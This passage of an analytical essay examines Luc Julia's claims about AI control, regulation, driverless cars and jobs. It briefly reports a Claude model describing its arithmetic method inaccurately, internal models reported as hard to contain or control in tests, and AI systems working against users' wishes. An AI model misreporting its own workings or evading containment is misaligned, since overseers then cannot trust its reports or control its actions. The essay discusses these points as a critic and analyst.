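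Extinction would take far more capable systems, access to something that can kill on a vast scale, and the failure of all attempts to stop them. Nobody knows how likely this is. But the examples do show that a machine can work against what its users want without malice or a human mind.

### "We know perfectly well"

Julia's confidence that people will stay in control depends partly on his claim in the 2019 book that "we know perfectly well how our systems function".

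Interpretability researchers have found otherwise. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a Claude model declines to answer questions, also traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Nobody had designed the method it actually used, and asking the model would not have revealed it. The researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

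Research in 2026 has moved a little toward Julia's position. Many researchers had thought that single neurons typically mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) likewise reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons may be easier to interpret than people had feared, but knowing what each one does isn't enough to predict how the whole model will behave.

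That behaviour is also difficult to change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts, which suggests that Anthropic does not fully understand the system.

### The fears of people who build the models

Julia told London Speaker Bureau that people control these machines "entirely". But Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their best internal models can be safely released. It also reported that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

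A sceptic can answer that AI companies profit from talk of powerful machines. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about AI's effects on society. These are fair reasons to be wary of executives' speeches, but they don't explain well why employees would say that their company should not release its next product.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a better answer in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people let it do. A badly behaved model can't move money or run a power station unless someone connects it, and organisations usually want a system to prove reliable on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. Permissions, monitoring and circuit breakers can then limit the damage even if the model's goals are wrong. These precautions make catastrophe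 less likely, provided that companies still take them while racing each other. On this view, people have to work to keep control of AI, whereas Julia treats control as a fact about machines.

### Punish the misuse, spare the research

Julia wants regulation because he thinks the danger comes from people. In the 2019 book, he calls for severe legal punishment for anyone who deliberately trains a system on racist or sexist sources, and for strict guidelines that developers must meet before the public can use a bot. But he says the law must not prescribe which data researchers use, because he thinks such a rule would lead to a "dictatorial world". He recalls that American researchers made rapid progress in the 1950s with practically no regulation, and he opposes taxing robots because he sees it as taxing innovation.

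Punishing bad intent would miss many of the failures he describes. He says Microsoft's mistakes with the chatbot Tay were certainly unintentional. He explains that face recognition works worse on dark skin when the training pictures show too few dark-skinned people. Guidelines before release could catch that problem, but only if they required developers to check their data. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. Developers can choose their sources, but they must look for bias and make the data sufficiently representative, which is close to Julia's own remedy.

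The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and phases in its obligations (Ho-Dac, 2024, *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*). Basdevant (2024), in *AI Act, what do we do now?*, finds it ironic that "artificial intelligence" was about to become a legal category when experts such as Julia say there is no such thing. This matters little in practice, because the Act defines an AI system by how it turns inputs into outputs and doesn't require it to be intelligent.

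Julia himself objects that the Act is too general and too slow. In Interactions' *Targeting intelligent AI regulation*, he describes three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and everything else. He says facial recognition makes people think of mass surveillance, but it can help surgeons repair faces. He would be delighted if the EU could exempt that use within a month, but he expects it to take three years while other countries move ahead.

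The surgery example doesn't work well, because the Act mostly classifies uses, not techniques. It bans, with exceptions, the police use of live facial recognition in public places. Software that maps a patient's face for an operation doesn't identify anyone. As a medical device it may count as high-risk, which means checks and paperwork but not a ban. His three levels also leave out the rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for these models, which lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful ones should assess. European policy therefore covers a danger that Julia dismisses.

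His complaint about speed has more merit. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk obligations were due in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these obligations to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Agreeing on a change that industry badly wanted therefore took about six months, much longer than Julia's month but far shorter than his three years.

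Barichella (2025) defends the Act as an imperfect but genuine attempt by democratic institutions to regain control of the sector. But influential people in France share Julia's worry about innovation. According to Jacquemelle's *Analyse de l'AI Act* (2023), Arthur Mensch, the founder of Mistral, said in 2023 that the draft could well hamper European innovation, and President Macron, on stage with him, agreed.

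### Should France build giant models?

Julia disagrees with Mensch about what Europe should build, and favours smaller, specialised systems. His February 2025 interview with Delano is headlined "There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI". He had already told London Speaker Bureau that methods based on big data use a disproportionate amount of power for small tasks, and that researchers should move towards "small data".

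Many French politicians want the opposite. In a 2026 question to the economy minister, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale said France could not be sovereign without controlling the whole chain, including its own chips and models. Mistral is the main hope for the models, and a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence questioned its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

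A specialised model doesn't always outperform a larger general one. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, which it had trained largely on financial documents. Xianzhi Li and colleagues then compared it with general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On a test of multi-step questions about company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%. Smaller models fine-tuned for a single job still scored highest on some of the other tests.

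Julia's advice is sound for a factory that needs to spot faulty parts, where a small model is cheaper and may well be better. It is riskier for a country, because developers often make good small models by training them on the output of a large one. If no one in Europe builds large models, European companies will depend on American or Chinese developers.

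## Have his predictions about driverless cars and jobs held up?

Julia's boldest prediction is in the headline of a franceinfo interview, Colombain (2019), *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist, and the driverless car never will"). Taken literally, the prediction about cars is false, because cars without drivers now carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities. But Julia's argument is about cars that can drive anywhere, and nobody has built one. He also predicted that automation would move people into better jobs. There is no sign of mass unemployment so far, but young people are finding it harder to get started in some occupations.

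### The levels of driving

Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, to describe how much of the driving a car does. Level 0 is an ordinary car.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | Takes over on request |
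| 4 | Drives itself within set areas or conditions, and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever and whenever a person could | Nothing |

A company running level 4 cars chooses where they go. It can map every street in advance, keep the cars off the road in snow, and add one city at a time. A level 5 car has no such limits. Scholly (2019), in *La voiture autonome... mais pas tout de suite !*, describes it as the "real" driverless car, able to go anywhere in town, in the country or on the motorway. Under the standard, a level 5 car may still stop for a flood or blizzard that would stop a competent human driver.

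### Situations nobody programmed

In the 2019 book, Julia and Khayat argue that a car has no intelligence to handle situations outside its programming. Developers give it the rules of the road and train it on huge collections of pictures, but some special cases will remain however many millions of miles it drives. Julia still held part of this view in autumn 2025, when he told Capgemini Research Institute that Renault's test tracks would "never cover every possible scenario".

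The book's example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Julia and Khayat write that the system treated a cyclist as too improbable at that place and time. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the woman, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it discarded the record of her movement at each switch. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crossing. That is one of the most predictable things a pedestrian can do, so the crash is better evidence of bad engineering than of situations that nobody could foresee.

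Many people in the industry shared Julia's conclusion. In the same month as the franceinfo interview, Chesterton (2019) reported in *True autonomous cars will never work* that John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, did not expect there would ever be cars that could drive on any road in any weather. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that full automation everywhere might never be possible, or was at least many years away, but that more limited systems would come sooner.

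Elon Musk was the best-known optimist. In *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, Korosec (2015) reports that he thought Tesla was two years from a car that could handle any road in any condition. That forecast failed badly, and Julia's has done much better. In November 2026 Julia accused Musk of lying, in an interview AgoraVox published as *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026), or "Elon Musk has been lying since 2014". If he means self-driving, the date fits, since Tesla announced Autopilot in October 2014. But missed deadlines don't prove that Musk lied, because he may have believed he would meet them.

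### What the robotaxis have done

Waymo was completing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to McKinsey's *‘The inflection point has arrived’*. In February 2026 Waymo put the figure at over 400,000. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Europe is far behind. The few European cities with commercial services rely entirely on American or Chinese technology, according to a paper from the French government's planning commission (HCSP, 2026). The French station RTL tried out an autonomous shuttle on a motorway south-west of Paris for *Ça fait un drôle de sentiment quand le volant tourne tout seul* (2026). Julia's headline may therefore still sound right to many people in France.

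The best evidence on safety is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025). It compares crashes involving Waymo cars with no human driver to estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The researchers work for Waymo, and the 85% figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. The study also cannot show whether the cars kill fewer people, since human drivers in the United States would cause less than one death on average over that distance.

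Even so, 56.7 million miles is about 70 lifetimes of driving for an average American. The cars must have met a great many situations that no engineer had listed, and they handled most of them. That is hard to explain if a car can only handle what people have programmed.

Engineers can't list every situation, but Julia's argument doesn't show that a car will fail in the ones they leave out. Someone who has never seen a kangaroo will still brake for one. A car can do much the same using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and can detect something solid in the lane without identifying it. Julia told Capgemini Research Institute that Renault uses simulation to test odd cases, such as a kangaroo jumping in front of the car.

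Driverless cars depend heavily on their sensors. A Waymo executive told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar give its cars "an additional safety net". Tesla relies on cameras alone. Musk has admitted that its robotaxis have trouble late at night because they miss small animals in the dark, according to *Elon Musk reconnaît que les robotaxis de Tesla ont un « problème »* on the French site Developpez.com. The problem seems to lie in what the cameras can see, and a different sensor can help with that, so it may support Julia's example of the cat at night less than it first appears to.

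Robotaxis still rely on remote workers. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a situation, it can send a worker a query, such as whether a lane is closed, and use the answer while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is too few to steer the cars continuously, but the workers help with some situations that the software can't handle alone.

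In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also sent requests for confirmation, and Waymo's engineers had not foreseen thousands of dead lights at once. So many requests arrived together that the replies came late and cars blocked junctions.

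A Waymo car made a more ordinary mistake in 2025, when it made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers in San Bruno, California, according to newmobility.news. The officers stopped the car but left because there was no driver to fine. Since July 2026, police in the state have been able to penalise the manufacturer.

### What would prove him wrong

None of this refutes the claim about level 5. Waymo could add a hundred cities and still have a level 4 service if its cars could not drive outside them. But its record does weaken Julia's reason for saying "never". If a car can cope with unlisted situations in San Francisco, having more of them in the countryside doesn't make level 5 impossible. It may make level 5 very slow to develop or too expensive to be worth building, which is why Rajkumar's "may never" is easier to defend than Julia's "never".

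A single car could disprove Julia's prediction about driverless cars, though no amount of waiting could prove it. No car has passed a fair test, which would send it to randomly chosen addresses in several countries, including places the developer had never mapped, in ordinary local weather and with no remote help. To pass, the car would have to complete as many trips as local drivers and crash no more often.

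A small version of the test took place in Slovenia in November 2026. Two owners sent their Teslas towards each other on roads wide enough for only one car, using the company's supervised "Full Self-Driving" software. San Vicente's *Quand 2 Tesla sont face à face sur une route de montagne* (2026) reports that the software did well in the mountains but got stuck in a loop at the far end of a village. The cars were level 2, because a person had to be ready to take over throughout, but a level 5 car would need to handle the same sort of road.

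### Saving lives with a driver at the wheel

Julia has long seen safety benefits in automated driving. In his 2019 book he says cars like Tesla's are an important step that will eventually save tens of thousands of lives, and that he would sooner trust his children to an autonomous car than let them drive themselves. *Driving the future of technology*, a more recent interview in The Buzz Business, quotes him as saying that "AI will not completely replace human drivers", but he also says there that road deaths worldwide could fall by 90%. That would mean more than a million fewer deaths a year.

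There is good evidence for automatic emergency braking, one of the features he praises. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, found in 2017 that cars with it had about half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without it. US regulators estimated in 2024 that requiring a stronger version in all new cars would save at least 360 lives a year. At that rate, saving 10,000 people in the United States would take 28 years, so "tens of thousands" is plausible over decades. A 90% cut is far beyond anything driver assistance has achieved. Drivers who have little to do may stop watching the road, and in 2024 the same institute found little evidence that level 2 systems prevent crashes.

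### Robots at Renault

On jobs, Julia and Khayat start with the *canuts*, the Lyon silk workers who rebelled in the 1830s and 1840s because they feared new looms would put them out of work. They concede that robots destroyed some jobs but say the machines also took over strenuous work. When Renault brought robots into its factories in the 1960s, they write, it quickly found other posts for many of the skilled workers who lost their jobs. They call "absurd" an OECD prediction that AI would eliminate 8% of jobs.

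*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, gives the nearest OECD figure, an estimate that 9% of jobs were automatable. Automatable meant that machines could technically do most of the tasks in a job, and the paper warns against reading the figure as a forecast of job losses. Julia may be right to reject 8% as a forecast, but the example of Renault doesn't show that he is. French carmakers were growing fast in the 1960s and unemployment was very low, so displaced workers could easily be placed in other jobs.

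Julia later gave a far larger number himself, saying in INfluencia's *en 2035, 85% des métiers d’aujourd’hui n’existeront plus* (2021) that 85% of today's occupations would be gone by 2035. He is still optimistic, arguing that every occupation or task that machines take over gives rise to more new ones, which are more satisfying for people who train and adapt. But occupations rarely vanish. In 2016, the economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator. For Julia to be right, most of the others would have to disappear within nine years.

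### Why Japan and Germany don't settle it

Julia and Khayat also point out that Japan and Germany have many robots and low unemployment. This shows that a country can have both, but it doesn't show that robots spare jobs, because an ageing population and a shortage of workers may have led both countries to buy robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that ageing countries do adopt more of them. Training, exports and labour law also affect unemployment.

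A better method is to compare areas within one country that had different industries before robots arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for the United States in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

For Germany, by contrast, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found no effect of robots on total employment between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but job growth in services offset the loss. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a new occupation, much as Julia says happened at Renault. The whole loss in manufacturing came from firms creating fewer jobs for young people entering the labour market.

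Dauth and colleagues also found that productivity rose in regions with more robots while workers' share of income fell. This supports Julia on what he considers the real question, whether the people who create the technology get richer while others stagnate. He says society can no longer put off answering it. But he opposes a tax on robots, which is one way of sharing the gains.

### Generative AI and the young

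Julia expects generative AI to help workers much as earlier tools did. He told Politique Internationale, in *AI in service of mobility*, that it would give Renault's designers and marketing staff "invaluable assistance", and that some occupations were becoming more flexible. He also told Capgemini Research Institute that he stopped around 70% of his projects within a year, usually because they didn't work out in practice. Sometimes workers found a tool too complicated or didn't like it. These failures are a good reason to expect jobs to change more slowly than the technology.

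National employment figures are mostly consistent with his prediction about jobs so far. Yale University's Budget Lab found no break in US employment statistics since ChatGPT's release, except for people under 30 in information technology, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* (2026).

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked more closely at young workers, using monthly payroll records covering millions of American workers. They compared occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, and compared workers within the same firm so that a bad year for one company would not look like an effect of AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. In August 2026 they reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap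 for Young...* that employment in this group was 19% below that of their peers. Firms can open such a gap just by hiring fewer beginners, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

The pattern is similar in France. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.

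Statistics Canada is more sceptical and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which a weak economy could explain. A weak economy could also explain part of the French and American declines, because interest rates rose sharply at about the time ChatGPT appeared. It explains less well why occupations exposed to AI did worse than others, particularly within the same firm.

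Julia was right that there would be no wave of dismissals, at least up to 2026. But his Renault example concerns people who already worked there. A firm that stops hiring beginners can't move them to other jobs, and the training he recommends is of little use to beginners unless someone then hires them.
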